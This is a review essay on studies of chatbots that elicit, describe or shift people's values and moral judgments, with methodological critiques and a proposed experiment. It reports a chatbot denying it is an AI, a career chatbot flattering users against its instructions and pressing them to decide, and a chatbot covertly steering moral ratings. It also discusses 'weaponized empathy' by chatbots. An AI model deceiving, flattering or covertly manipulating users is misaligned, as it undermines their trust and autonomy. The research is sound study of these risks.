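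GPT-4 then asked what a chatbot should consider when answering. People often begin with slogans, such as "Abortion is murder", so GPT-4 was instructed to ask further questions. It could ask about a meaningful choice they had made or a person they admired, and what they or that person had paid attention to.

Klingefjord and colleagues use "value" narrowly, to mean something a person considers when making a choice that matters in itself and not just as a means. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the wish for quiet reflects a value. GPT-4 described each participant's value on a card with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

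Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from living by one card to living by another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers call a new value wiser than an old one if someone who has learned the new value no longer needs the old one. The new value may clarify what was important in the old one, or balance it against other concerns. For example, participants thought it wiser to help a user work out their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

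When most voters agreed that moving from one value to another was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the first to the second. This map, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judged it wiser than other high-scoring values.

The PageRank ranking is partly meant to give weight to experience without appointing experts. Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is a single example, and people who have faced a decision aren't necessarily wise about it.

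About 89% of participants felt that their values were well represented. After seeing one neighbouring value that others had voted wiser than their own and one that others had voted less wise, 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly. About 70% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants also reported a clearer idea of what was important to them.

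Accepting that someone else's value ranks above one's own could be a moral gain if the ranking is right. The votes are weak evidence that it is, because Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result and that a convincing story might sway people. A simple check would be to write equally persuasive stories about people moving in the opposite direction. If participants called those people wiser too, they would be responding to the storytelling. The kidney experiment gives some reason to worry about this, since participants given random feedback readily accepted opposite descriptions of themselves.

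### A profile drawn from a month of chat

Philosophers have proposed moral mirrors that would infer a person's values from everyday records. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested a simple version with 20 people with an average age of 23. For about a month, they chatted with Day, a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to behave like a curious friend, and its instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about work, family, food and games.

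Participants also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. Then, in a two-hour session, they examined how the AI had interpreted their chats. They first explored a map of the topics they had discussed, then read answers the AI had written on their behalf to five questions. Participants had chosen three of the questions themselves, as ones they would ask a potential friend. Each question had four unlabelled answers, and participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

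| What the AI's answer was based on | Question about wealth | Question about community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month of chat | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People could clearly tell a portrait of themselves from its opposite, so they weren't accepting whatever they read, though a stranger's profile would have been a harder test. The month of chat took more than three hours on average but produced only slightly better answers than a 20-minute questionnaire. Answers based on random values still scored near the middle of the scale, partly because they were vague and agreeable.

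Finally, participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One was based on their questionnaire answers, and the other on the AI's attempt to answer the same questionnaire using only the chats. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart from the questionnaire, partly because it reflected how they had described themselves. Some of those who preferred the AI's chart had misread questions or suspected that they had chosen middle answers to be safe.

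On a six-point scale, the AI's answers fell within one point of the participant's own 64% of the time, compared with 44% for two random answers. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but only seven thought it can have them.

### Where the profile went wrong

The AI tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Its explanations for individual answers show several other kinds of mistake:

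| What the item asked about | AI's score | Person's score | The AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure and stable country | 2 | 5 | He had never brought it up |
| Being wealthy | 2 | 5 | He had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch |
| Caring for nature | 2 | 6 | It missed the link he saw between nature and his meditation |
| Never being shamed | 6 | 3 | She had described herself as embarrassed to exist |
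| Having power over people | 5 | 2 | He enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot |

The first mistake is to assume that people don't care about a topic because they haven't mentioned it. Suppose that 5% of people who care about national security would mention it to a chatbot in a given month, compared with 1% of people who don't care. If we start with a 50% estimate that Ana cares, a month in which she doesn't mention it should lower our estimate only to 49%.

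Participants sometimes accepted these conclusions. The man in the first row had rated national security 5 out of 6, but after reading that he never talked about it, he decided that the AI's low score was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A woman who had rated her concern for nature 5 also thought the AI's score of 2 was fair, because she did little to help the environment. Her revision has a better basis because she compared her stated concern with her conduct, though she could instead have concluded that she cares about nature and ought to do more.

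Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations influenced people as well as informing them. The study didn't measure people's choices before or after the session, so it can't show which revisions made their self-descriptions more accurate. The largest change in the surveys was in how helpful participants thought chatbots were for understanding their own thoughts and feelings, with a quarter moving to "strongly agree". This is their opinion of the tool, and without a comparison group, it may partly reflect that they enjoyed two hours of attention to their lives.

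### "Weaponized empathy"

A system can use an accurate description of someone's values to manipulate her. Yun and colleagues call this "weaponized empathy", meaning responses that sound caring but serve to steer a person or extract information from her. Suppose Ana tells a letting agency's chatbot that she misses her daughter in the evenings. The chatbot could then describe an overpriced flat as a way to be home for bedtime. That description might match her values perfectly and still lead her to a bad choice.

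Yun and colleagues argue that people are worse at resisting manipulation by a machine than by another person. Human manipulators usually have recognisable motives, such as money or status, and may give themselves away by their expression or tone. A chatbot has no face to read, and users can't inspect the objectives its developer trained into it. Even an honest-looking explanation of its reasoning doesn't reveal whose interests the chatbot serves.

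This is an argument about how companies could use such systems, and the study didn't test manipulation. People also fail to spot many human con artists, so the contrast may be less sharp than Yun and colleagues suggest. The study does show how readily people talk to a friendly program, since participants chatted for more than two hours longer than required. In one published excerpt, Day denies being an AI. Seventeen of the 20 participants worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles.

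Yun and colleagues recommend adding friction. The system should ask for the person's own view before giving its own, present reasons for and against its conclusion, show its uncertainty, and link each claim to the messages that support it. They also want it to keep emotional support separate from advice. The links would have shown the man who accepted the verdict on national security that no messages supported it.

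### Letting people edit the model

*From Weights to Words*, published in July 2026, lets people correct a preference model while it is learning. The researchers had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a set of everyday moral dilemmas and condense those reasons into ten dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. They then estimated where each option falls on each dimension, so the logistic choice model can describe a person with ten named weights instead of thousands that nobody can interpret.

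In one experiment, 450 people each chose the more ethical or understandable action in 20 dilemmas. One group did only this. The others saw three inferences about themselves after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Some could keep or remove each inference, and the rest could change its strength on a five-level scale from "downplay" to "prioritize". In a parallel experiment, 449 people chose between films.

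The program then looked for weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

misfit with the choices + μ × squared distance from the edited statements

A further term, omitted here, keeps the weights from growing too large. The constant μ sets how much the edits count. Suppose Ana's choices alone suggest a weight of 2 for privacy, but she has removed every statement that she values privacy, which pulls the weight towards 0. The fitted weight will usually fall between 0 and 2, and closer to 0 if μ is large.

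The table compares models that used the edits with models fitted to the same people's choices alone. Participants also saw a summary of their preferences from each model and said which they preferred. A positive rating means they preferred the summary from the model that used their edits.

| What people could do | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films | Summary rating, dilemmas | Summary rating, films |
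|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove statements | +4.5 points | −0.7 points | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Change their strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points | +0.64 | +1.37 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the small drop for films. The edits helped less as the program saw more choices.

The gains for dilemmas suggest that people know something about their reasons that their choices alone don't reveal. This extends Morris and colleagues' findings on choices of homes and films to moral judgments. But people may also have made later choices to fit the statements they had confirmed. The researchers tested accuracy on choices from the same session, so they can't separate the two explanations.

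The wording of the statements also matters. Few people would want to remove the claim that they prioritise moral integrity. Someone low on this dimension is described as a person who "prioritizes outcomes over ethical consistency", which is roughly how critics describe utilitarians. A utilitarian told that she underweights integrity would be reading a contested moral view presented as a fact about her. She could change the strength of the statement, but she couldn't rename the dimension or add her own.

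The film results also show that a person's approval of a summary is a poor measure of its accuracy. People who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the summary that used their edits, although it predicted their choices no better than the one that ignored the edits.

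## Chatbots used as thinking partners on moral and personal dilemmas

A chatbot used as a thinking partner asks questions to help a person think and leaves the decision to her, whereas GPT-4's task when it interviewed people about stealing bread was to predict their answers. This resembles the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed, and researchers have now built several such chatbots and tested them in randomised experiments. Some experiments found that people reflected more broadly or argued better. Others found that chatbots shifted people's values and moral ratings, and that people's opinions of the chatbot did not reveal the shift.

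### Asking about what a person has left out

Suppose Ana's neighbour is still deciding whether to have a child. He writes a lot about money and childcare, mentions in passing that he would love to be a father, and leaves out his own childhood. An ordinary chatbot might just ask him more about money, since he has written so much about it.

In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that tracks what a person has covered. A language model sorts the person's thoughts into three main categories: internal (feelings and values), external (facts, practical limits and other people) and experiential (past experiences). It also counts elaborations, the explanations or details they add to a thought. Coverage is the number of thoughts plus the number of elaborations, and average depth is coverage divided by the number of thoughts.

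| Category | Thoughts | Elaborations | Coverage | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Internal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At each turn, the program chooses at random, with a set probability, whether to explore or deepen. To explore, it asks a prepared question from the category with the least coverage, such as what lessons from his past might help him decide. To deepen, it picks a thought with few elaborations, and the language model writes a follow-up question, perhaps about what he imagines enjoying about fatherhood. If he said little when asked about a thought before, the program is less likely to return to that thought.

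The researchers recruited 128 people facing a big decision, such as whether to change jobs, buy a home or have a child. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts alone until they had nothing to add. Half then talked to this chatbot for at least ten turns. The other half talked to one that used the same language model and had instructions to broaden and deepen their thinking, but kept no counts.

Of the people who used the counting chatbot, 72% agreed that its questions had helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the others. They also used fewer words associated with analysis (d = −0.51) and more associated with emotion (d = 0.35) and intuition (d = 0.24). The two groups were about equally likely to say the questions had helped them elaborate.

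The counts clearly changed the conversations, but they may not have improved anyone's thinking. Some of the prepared questions asked about "gut feelings" and what the person's heart wanted, so users had an obvious reason to agree that the questions involved heart and gut. The software also treated past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, and people naturally use them when answering questions about the past. Nobody had to reach a decision, so the study can't show whether people decided better.

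Tarvirdians and colleagues also say that their chatbot preserved each person's dominant way of thinking. But among people whose first piece of writing was unusually emotional, emotional wording fell by the same amount with both chatbots (d = −1.14). Some fall was likely whatever the chatbot did, because people selected for an extreme result are usually less extreme the next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

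### Asking the person to interpret the pattern

A lopsided reflection isn't necessarily a mistake. The neighbour may have decided that money matters most, or he may be avoiding memories of his own father, and the counts would be the same in both cases. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, therefore made the chatbot pause whenever it was about to switch categories. It describes the pattern it has found and asks three questions:

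1. Do you recognise this pattern?
2. Why might it be there?
3. What would you like to explore next?

The chatbot doesn't reveal which category it would have chosen. This is a kind of model feedback, although the model describes how a person is thinking rather than what they prefer. The chatbot also lets the person decide whether the pattern is a problem.

The study recorded 232 pauses among 62 participants, all facing major decisions. People recognised the pattern 89% of the time. The researchers sorted participants' explanations into nine kinds. The most common were a deliberate priority (28%), a tendency people diagnosed in themselves (20%) and an emotion (14%). One person, for example, reported trying hard to rationalise negative emotions instead of confronting them. In one set of 19 pauses with very similar coverage, people gave eight of the nine kinds of explanation. The earlier chatbot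 would have responded to all 19 the same way.

People chose the category the chatbot would have picked in 45% of cases. When they continued the conversation, 74% of their choices moved away from the category they had covered most. Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that seeing the pattern influenced whether people broadened their thinking. But if all three categories were on offer, someone choosing at random would move away 67% of the time. The study also had no comparison group that chose without seeing the pattern.

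The explanations are also hard to verify and could be plausible guesses of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. For example, a man who says he put money first on purpose may have thought of that reason only when the chatbot asked.

### Better arguments in group discussions

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) studied moral reasoning directly by asking 217 university students how to program a self-driving car for an unavoidable crash. The car could protect its passenger, swerve to save ten pedestrians, or choose at random. The students discussed this online for ten minutes, in groups of three or in pairs joined by an AI agent posing as a third student. Some agents were supportive and sought consensus, while others were contrarian and questioned what the students said. Only about a quarter of the students in the AI groups detected the agent.

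Coders checked whether each claim came with a reason or a qualification. For example, "because ten people would live" is a reason for the claim "the car should swerve." In groups with a supportive agent, an average of 86% of claims had at least one of these, compared with 77% in groups with a contrarian agent and 76% in groups without AI. The gap between the supportive and human-only groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028).

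The researchers measured this during the discussion, when students may have been matching the style of a partner who gave reasons. Afterwards, the students made the decision again on their own and explained it in writing. About a fifth had changed their minds, with no reliable difference between the conditions, and the written explanations were no more complex in the AI groups. The score also doesn't measure how good the reasons are.

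Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether a benefit remains once the chatbot has gone. In their experiment, 1,173 Americans each discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. For seven minutes beforehand, each person did one of three things:

- talked to a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason
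- wrote answers to similar questions alone
- watched an unrelated video.

Participants then held text discussions in groups of three, without AI. The researchers scored each group on a standard index of discussion quality, based on how well people justified their claims, respected other views and looked for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written alone (d = 0.27), so writing alone made little difference. The gains were largest in groups whose members disagreed, and chatbot users also reported more empathy for people on the other side.

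This experiment is the strongest evidence that a thinking partner can help. It was large and randomised, compared the chatbot with similar questions on a page, and measured how people then treated each other. However, the same language model guided people's reflection and scored their discussions, so it may have favoured people who had picked up its phrasing. Its scores agreed well with those of a second model and of human raters, but the human raters checked only 108 messages, too few to rule out a slight bias. The index also measures how people argue, so a group could score well while arguing respectfully for a bad policy.

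### When a chatbot ignores its instructions

In another trial, a chatbot did slightly worse than an online survey. Young adults reflected on their careers for four days, either by talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical survey questions. In the larger of the trial's two studies, which 224 people completed, chatbot users were less committed to their career plans and more doubtful about them afterwards than survey users. The differences were small, at 0.04 to 0.08 on a standardised scale. Chatbot users were also more flexible about their careers and, a month later, were exploring a wider range of options. This could help someone who had settled on a career too early.

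Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, looked for an explanation by coding all 17,930 turns of the trial's conversations. The chatbot followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on the length of its replies, but often broke the rules about its manner. It was told not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its turns. It was also told to challenge people gently, which it almost never did.

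The praise had no detectable link to how people fared, but the people the chatbot pressed most often to decide ended up the most doubtful. Nepal and colleagues suspect that the pressure caused the doubt, though the chatbot may also have pressed doubtful people more, because it asked again whenever someone hesitated. Either way, nobody can tell from a chatbot's instructions alone how neutral it will be.

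### A temporary shift towards personal concerns

A chatbot that recommends nothing still raises some considerations and not others. *Deflecting the Value Compass* describes a preregistered experiment on whether this selection affects people's values. Two hundred American adults read three real dilemmas and wrote advice on each. One dilemma was about a 23-year-old who wanted to move out but provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability. Another was about whether to take a better job in a different city when a partner liked the current city.

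People dealt with the first and third dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The chatbots' instructions described them as thinking partners and told them not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

After writing each piece of advice, people read 19 short descriptions of a person and rated how similar they were to that person, from 1 to 6. The researchers grouped the ratings into openness to change, self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature). The main score compares the first two groups with the last two:

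personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

The 4 and 3 are the numbers of descriptions in those groups. Suppose Ana's average ratings are 4.5 for openness, 3 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her score is 3.86 − 4.5 = −0.64, so she leans towards social concerns. If her self-enhancement rating were 4 instead, her score would be −0.21.

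That rise of 0.43 equals the average effect of talking to ChatGPT compared with reading the fixed text. The effect was 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, and the three standardised effects ranged from d = 0.37 to 0.51. By the third dilemma, the differences from the fixed-text group had almost disappeared.

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, meaning people reported caring more about their own success. Their unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly changed. The paper also reports each group of values relative to a person's average rating, which makes concern for others appear to fall.

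The experiment doesn't show whether this made them better or worse advisers. There is no correct answer to how much weight a person should give a career against a partner's wishes. Someone advising the young carer might have overlooked his need for a life of his own until the conversation drew attention to it. Another adviser might have started to give the sibling's needs too little weight. The researchers didn't score which option people recommended, so it is also unclear whether the shift affected their advice.

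The cause is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have passed on the individualism of the Western cultures whose values they tend to express. But people who used a chatbot also spent about four minutes longer on the task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of extra thinking.

People's ratings of the chatbot's quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not reliably predict whose values shifted. This is a problem for preference elicitation, because a program that measures someone's values right after a conversation could record a temporary change in emphasis as a lasting priority.

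### A chatbot told to change moral ratings

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change their rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

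The persuading chatbot had instructions to act as a neutral coach, to use questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was trying to move the person's rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, for example by bringing up the pressures on the manager. If it was below 5, the chatbot tried to increase it, for example by bringing up the harm to others. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

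| Average rating | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (the same 47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants rated the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and the researchers infer that participants were unaware of its influence. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still give it an average rating for how convincing it is.

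A more serious problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would also move them in that direction. Someone who rates an act 8 because they are in a harsh mood will probably rate it lower next time, whatever the chatbot says.

The paper's overall measure of persuasion makes this problem worse. Suppose one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 4 to 5. After persuading chats, both changes count as successes, worth 1/8 and 1/4, for an average of 0.19. After neutral chats, the measure counts every fall as negative, so the same changes are worth −1/8 and 1/4, for an average of 0.06. The same drift therefore looks three times as large in the persuasion condition.

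The researchers checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral-chat ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed detectably during the five-minute chat, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the ratings that started above 5 fell even though nobody had argued against them (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this stability as evidence of lasting persuasion, but the gap between the two sets of ratings was narrowing, so the chatbot may partly have sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

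The printed effect sizes are also unreliable, because they don't match the paper's t values. For the immediate comparison between persuading and neutral chats, the paper reports d = 0.181, but its t value of 3.514 from 51 people implies about 0.49 (3.514 / √51). At two weeks, it reports 0.413, but the t value implies about 0.31. The effect therefore seems to have shrunk, although the paper describes it as growing.

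The much larger effect sizes in the paper, from 0.735 to 2.269, appear to be standard deviations printed by mistake. For example, the average immediate change towards a stricter view was 1.25 points, and the printed effect size is 1.576. Dividing 1.25 by 1.576 gives 0.79, which fits the paper's p-value of 0.001, while an effect of 1.576 would have produced a far smaller p-value. With this correction, the effect of the stricter chats went from 0.79 to 0.65 over two weeks, and the effect of the lenient ones from 0.61 to 0.64. These are still substantial effects for a five-minute conversation.

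Since the neutral chats weren't about morality, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the chatbot's steering. Five minutes of balanced discussion about the manager might also have moderated people's views. A better experiment would have the control chatbot discuss the same act without trying to change people's ratings, and would randomly choose the direction in which the persuasive chatbot pushes. The persuasive chatbot would then sometimes have to push ratings away from the middle, in the opposite direction to regression to the mean.

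### Moral verdicts with and without reasons

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of AI with pressure from a group. Their 165 participants in Russia faced 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The others first heard scripted answers, which in 12 of the dilemmas went against the usual moral view. The answers came from one of three sources:

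- six actors on a video call, most of whom spoke before the participant
- a recorded robotic voice that participants believed was an AI system
- the same kind of voice, with a sentence or two of justification.

The researchers measured how far people's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, and treated a shorter distance as more conformity. The average distance was 1.12 with the unanimous group of actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only verdicts. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. On this measure, the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and the AI that gave only verdicts influenced them less.

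However, the paper also says that the predicted answers came from the control group. If they were the control group's own choices, a shorter distance would mean people had resisted the influence. The conclusion holds only if "predicted" refers to the scripted answers.

Participants gave answers aloud and also recorded answers privately. With the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, so many people were only pretending to agree. With the AI that gave reasons, just 2.6% differed. Venerina and colleagues conclude that its reasons had genuinely changed people's judgments, but matching answers show only that people were sincere. People have little reason to hide their opinion from a machine, and the match was even closer with the AI that gave only verdicts (0.8% differed), even though that AI seems to have had less influence.

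In interviews afterwards, one person who had heard the AI's reasons acknowledged "something of a hint" but said "the authorship was mine". That could be true, since people can adopt a reason they hear from someone else. But the reasons were very thin. The AI appealed to minimising harm in one sentence and to the doctrine that intentions matter more than outcomes in another. Such dilemmas are hard because these principles conflict, so hearing just one of them is a poor basis for a decision.

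### Telling reflection from influence

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. The Hong Kong chatbot fits this definition, even though it asked questions much as a Socratic assistant would and never told anyone what to think. The thinking partners that shifted people towards personal concerns don't fit it, because nobody had given those chatbots a hidden objective. A chatbot can therefore influence people's values without manipulating them, and it isn't neutral just because it asks questions.

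Not every change in a user's values is harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging whether an AI has distorted a user's values in a real conversation. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values. That feeling is weak evidence when people can't detect the AI's influence. In the kidney experiments, many people agreed with random descriptions of their priorities, and a view that a chatbot has steered someone towards can also feel like their own. Thoughtful integration is easier to check, because a transcript may show whether the person raised objections or applied the new reason to another case.

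Suppose Ana rates the manager's favouritism 8 out of 9, and a chatbot asks whether he was under pressure from his family. She decides that this partly excuses him and lowers her rating to 6. If pressure is an excuse, she has learned something, even if the chatbot was secretly trying to lower her rating. But if questions about the colleagues he passed over would have raised her rating to 9, it depends heavily on which questions the chatbot asked. Ana can't discover this by examining the questions she got, since each may be fair.

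She could ask the chatbot for the strongest case on the other side, and it could tell her about any aim it has. If she still gives the manager a 6 after hearing both cases and learning of any such aim, the rating is more likely to be her considered view. She could still be wrong about the manager, particularly if both cases left out the same facts.

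## What the studies share, where they differ, and how to test the question directly

Asking a chatbot for the other side of an argument can help Ana check one verdict about a manager. But researchers need comparison groups to find out whether elicitation improves people's judgment in general, and the groups they have chosen so far are very different.

| Case and study | What people gave | What they saw | Comparison | Outcome | Last test | AI used |
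|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisors: CONSIDER | Their view on a moral question | A summary of it and an opposing view | None | Not yet tested | None | Yes |
| Choice axioms: Nielsen and Rehbeck | Rules they accept, choices between gambles | Their own conflicts | Opposite rules | Revisions | Same session | No |
| Choice axioms: Benjamin and colleagues | Retirement choices | Their own conflicts | Placebo questions | Remaining conflicts | 2–4 weeks | No |
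| Introspection: Morris and colleagues | Choices of homes or films | Nothing | Observers | Match between reported and fitted weights | Same session | No |
| Decision aids: Witteman and colleagues | Ratings, rankings or trade-offs | Sometimes the best-fitting treatment | No exercise, or information only | Fit with stated values, decisional conflict | Varied, a year in one trial | Rarely, if ever |
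| Kidneys: Chan and colleagues | Opinions about patients' features | A random description of their values | No description | Choices between patients | Same session | Only pretended |
| Interviews: *From Weights to Words* | Choices in moral dilemmas | Inferences they could edit | Choices alone | How well the model predicted them | Same session | Yes |
| Interviews: Yun and colleagues | A month of chat and a questionnaire | A profile of their values | Random and opposite profiles | How much it sounded like them | Same session | Yes |
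| Thinking partners: Li and colleagues | Their view of a policy | Questions about their reasoning | A video, or writing alone | Quality of group discussion | Minutes later | Yes |
| Thinking partners: *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Advice and value ratings | Considerations raised in a chat | A fixed AI-written text | Value ratings | Next task | Yes |
| Thinking partners: *Brief chatbot interactions* | Moral ratings | Questions meant to shift them | A neutral chat | Moral ratings | 2 weeks | Yes |

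In the two studies closest to the full question, an AI system showed people inferences drawn from their own answers or chats. Both studies mainly evaluated the system. One measured how well the edited model predicted choices, and the other measured how much the profile sounded like the person it described. Neither measured whether people understood themselves better or made better judgments afterwards.

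Trials of decision aids did measure effects on people, but they measured how people felt more often than how well their choices suited them. Of the 43 trials that Witteman and colleagues reviewed, 29 reported decisional conflict and only 12 reported whether choices matched people's values.

### Where the evidence runs out

For elicitation to improve Ana's judgment, the questions have to bring out what matters to her, and the program has to describe it correctly. She then has to revise some judgments because of the description, the revisions have to be improvements, and she has to be able to judge just as well without the program.

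The evidence is strongest for the early steps. Questions can remind people of aims they had overlooked, and fitted weights can predict choices well when the list of features is sensible. People also respond to descriptions of themselves, sometimes even when the descriptions are random. No study has shown that a true description helps more than a false one.

The evidence that people correct their own conflicts has narrowed. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. They found that people were more likely to revise their gambles to fit a rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Some of the other results may reflect small samples, since conflicts with the opposite rules averaged only about 21 per rule. The effect for irrelevant alternatives appeared again, though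 it was smaller, in a new online experiment with 451 people. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice violations of the more complicated rules.

There is even less evidence that the revised judgments are better. Decision aids slightly improve how well patients' choices match their stated values, but using the aids may have shaped those values. There is no comparable result for moral judgments.

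There is also little evidence that people keep the benefit once the help stops. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the British behavioural research company BIT, reports an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI, a second could ask a chatbot for advice, and a third had to ask for it. A fourth had to use a chatbot that encouraged them to reflect and was instructed not to give answers.

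One problem tested the sunk-cost fallacy, letting money already spent influence a decision. People imagined that they had booked a room for a club meeting and then heard of a better one that was free. Without AI, they were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the original room if they had paid $300 than if they had paid $30. Compulsory advice reduced the gap to 16 points, while the reflective chatbot made no significant difference. Nobody had AI for the next sunk-cost problem, about a cinema ticket, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. But one earlier problem is very little practice, and the students who corrected many retirement choices did begin their second session with fewer conflicts.

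### Consistent and wrong

BIT also asked about two runaway trains. Denise can switch one to a side track, which would kill one person and save five. Frank can save five people from the other only by shoving a large man off a bridge. Among people who read about Denise first, those with the reflective chatbot gave more similar answers to the two cases than those without AI. BIT suggests that the chatbot made people notice the similarities and decide more consistently. But BIT notes that Kantian ethics distinguishes the cases, because Frank would be using the man as a means. People who treated the cases alike may have reasoned better, or they may have overlooked a difference that matters.

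Misleading someone can also make her more consistent. Suppose Ana's sister really values light and commute equally. Flat A scores 0.9 for light and 0.2 for commute, and flat B scores 0.5 and 0.8. With half the weight on each feature, B is better for her, by 0.65 to 0.55. A program falsely tells her that light carries 90% of the weight in her choices. If she adopts those weights, A wins by 0.83 to 0.53, and she will choose it every time she applies them exactly.

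Real choices are noisier, so the logistic choice model gives a better idea of what researchers would observe. Here both sets of weights add up to 10:

| | Before the feedback | After the false feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (light, commute) | (5, 5) | (9, 1) |
| Chance she picks B, the better flat for her | 73% | 5% |
| Chance she gives the same answer twice | 61% | 91% |

Researchers who counted only contradictions would record a large improvement, although she now nearly always picks the worse flat for her.

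### An experiment with five groups

Kidney allocation would suit such an experiment, because researchers already have lists of patient features, examples of false feedback and estimates of how often people reverse their answers. Everyone would start by saying which choice axioms they accept. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of five groups, with activities of about the same length:

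- **No elicitation.** People do unrelated puzzles.
- **Elicitation alone.** An AI system interviews people about which features of a patient should count, and they make 40 choices between patients. They see no model.
- **True model feedback.** People do the same, and the system then shows and explains the weights fitted to their choices.
- **Another person's model.** People do the same, but the system shows them another participant's weights and presents them as their own.
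- **Fixed text.** People answer no questions and read an AI-written text about the considerations that such interviews usually raise.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Fixed text and no elicitation | Reading and thinking about the considerations |
| Elicitation alone and no elicitation | Answering questions, including the thought this prompts |
| Elicitation alone and fixed text | Answering questions as opposed to reading about the topic |
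| True feedback and elicitation alone | Seeing a description of oneself, including any effect of suggestion |
| Another person's model and elicitation alone | Suggestion |
| True feedback and another person's model | The accuracy of the description |

The last comparison matters most because it tests whether feedback works because it is accurate. Chan and colleagues proposed a similar comparison in 2020, between their random assessments and those of a genuine model.

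Some people would by chance get a stranger's model that resembles their own, so researchers should also measure how far each person moves towards the model they saw. Suppose Ana's early choices give children 50% of the weight, the stranger's model gives them 90%, and her later choices give them 60%. She has moved a quarter of the way towards the stranger's model, since (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. The group that saw no model shows how much people's choices change without one.

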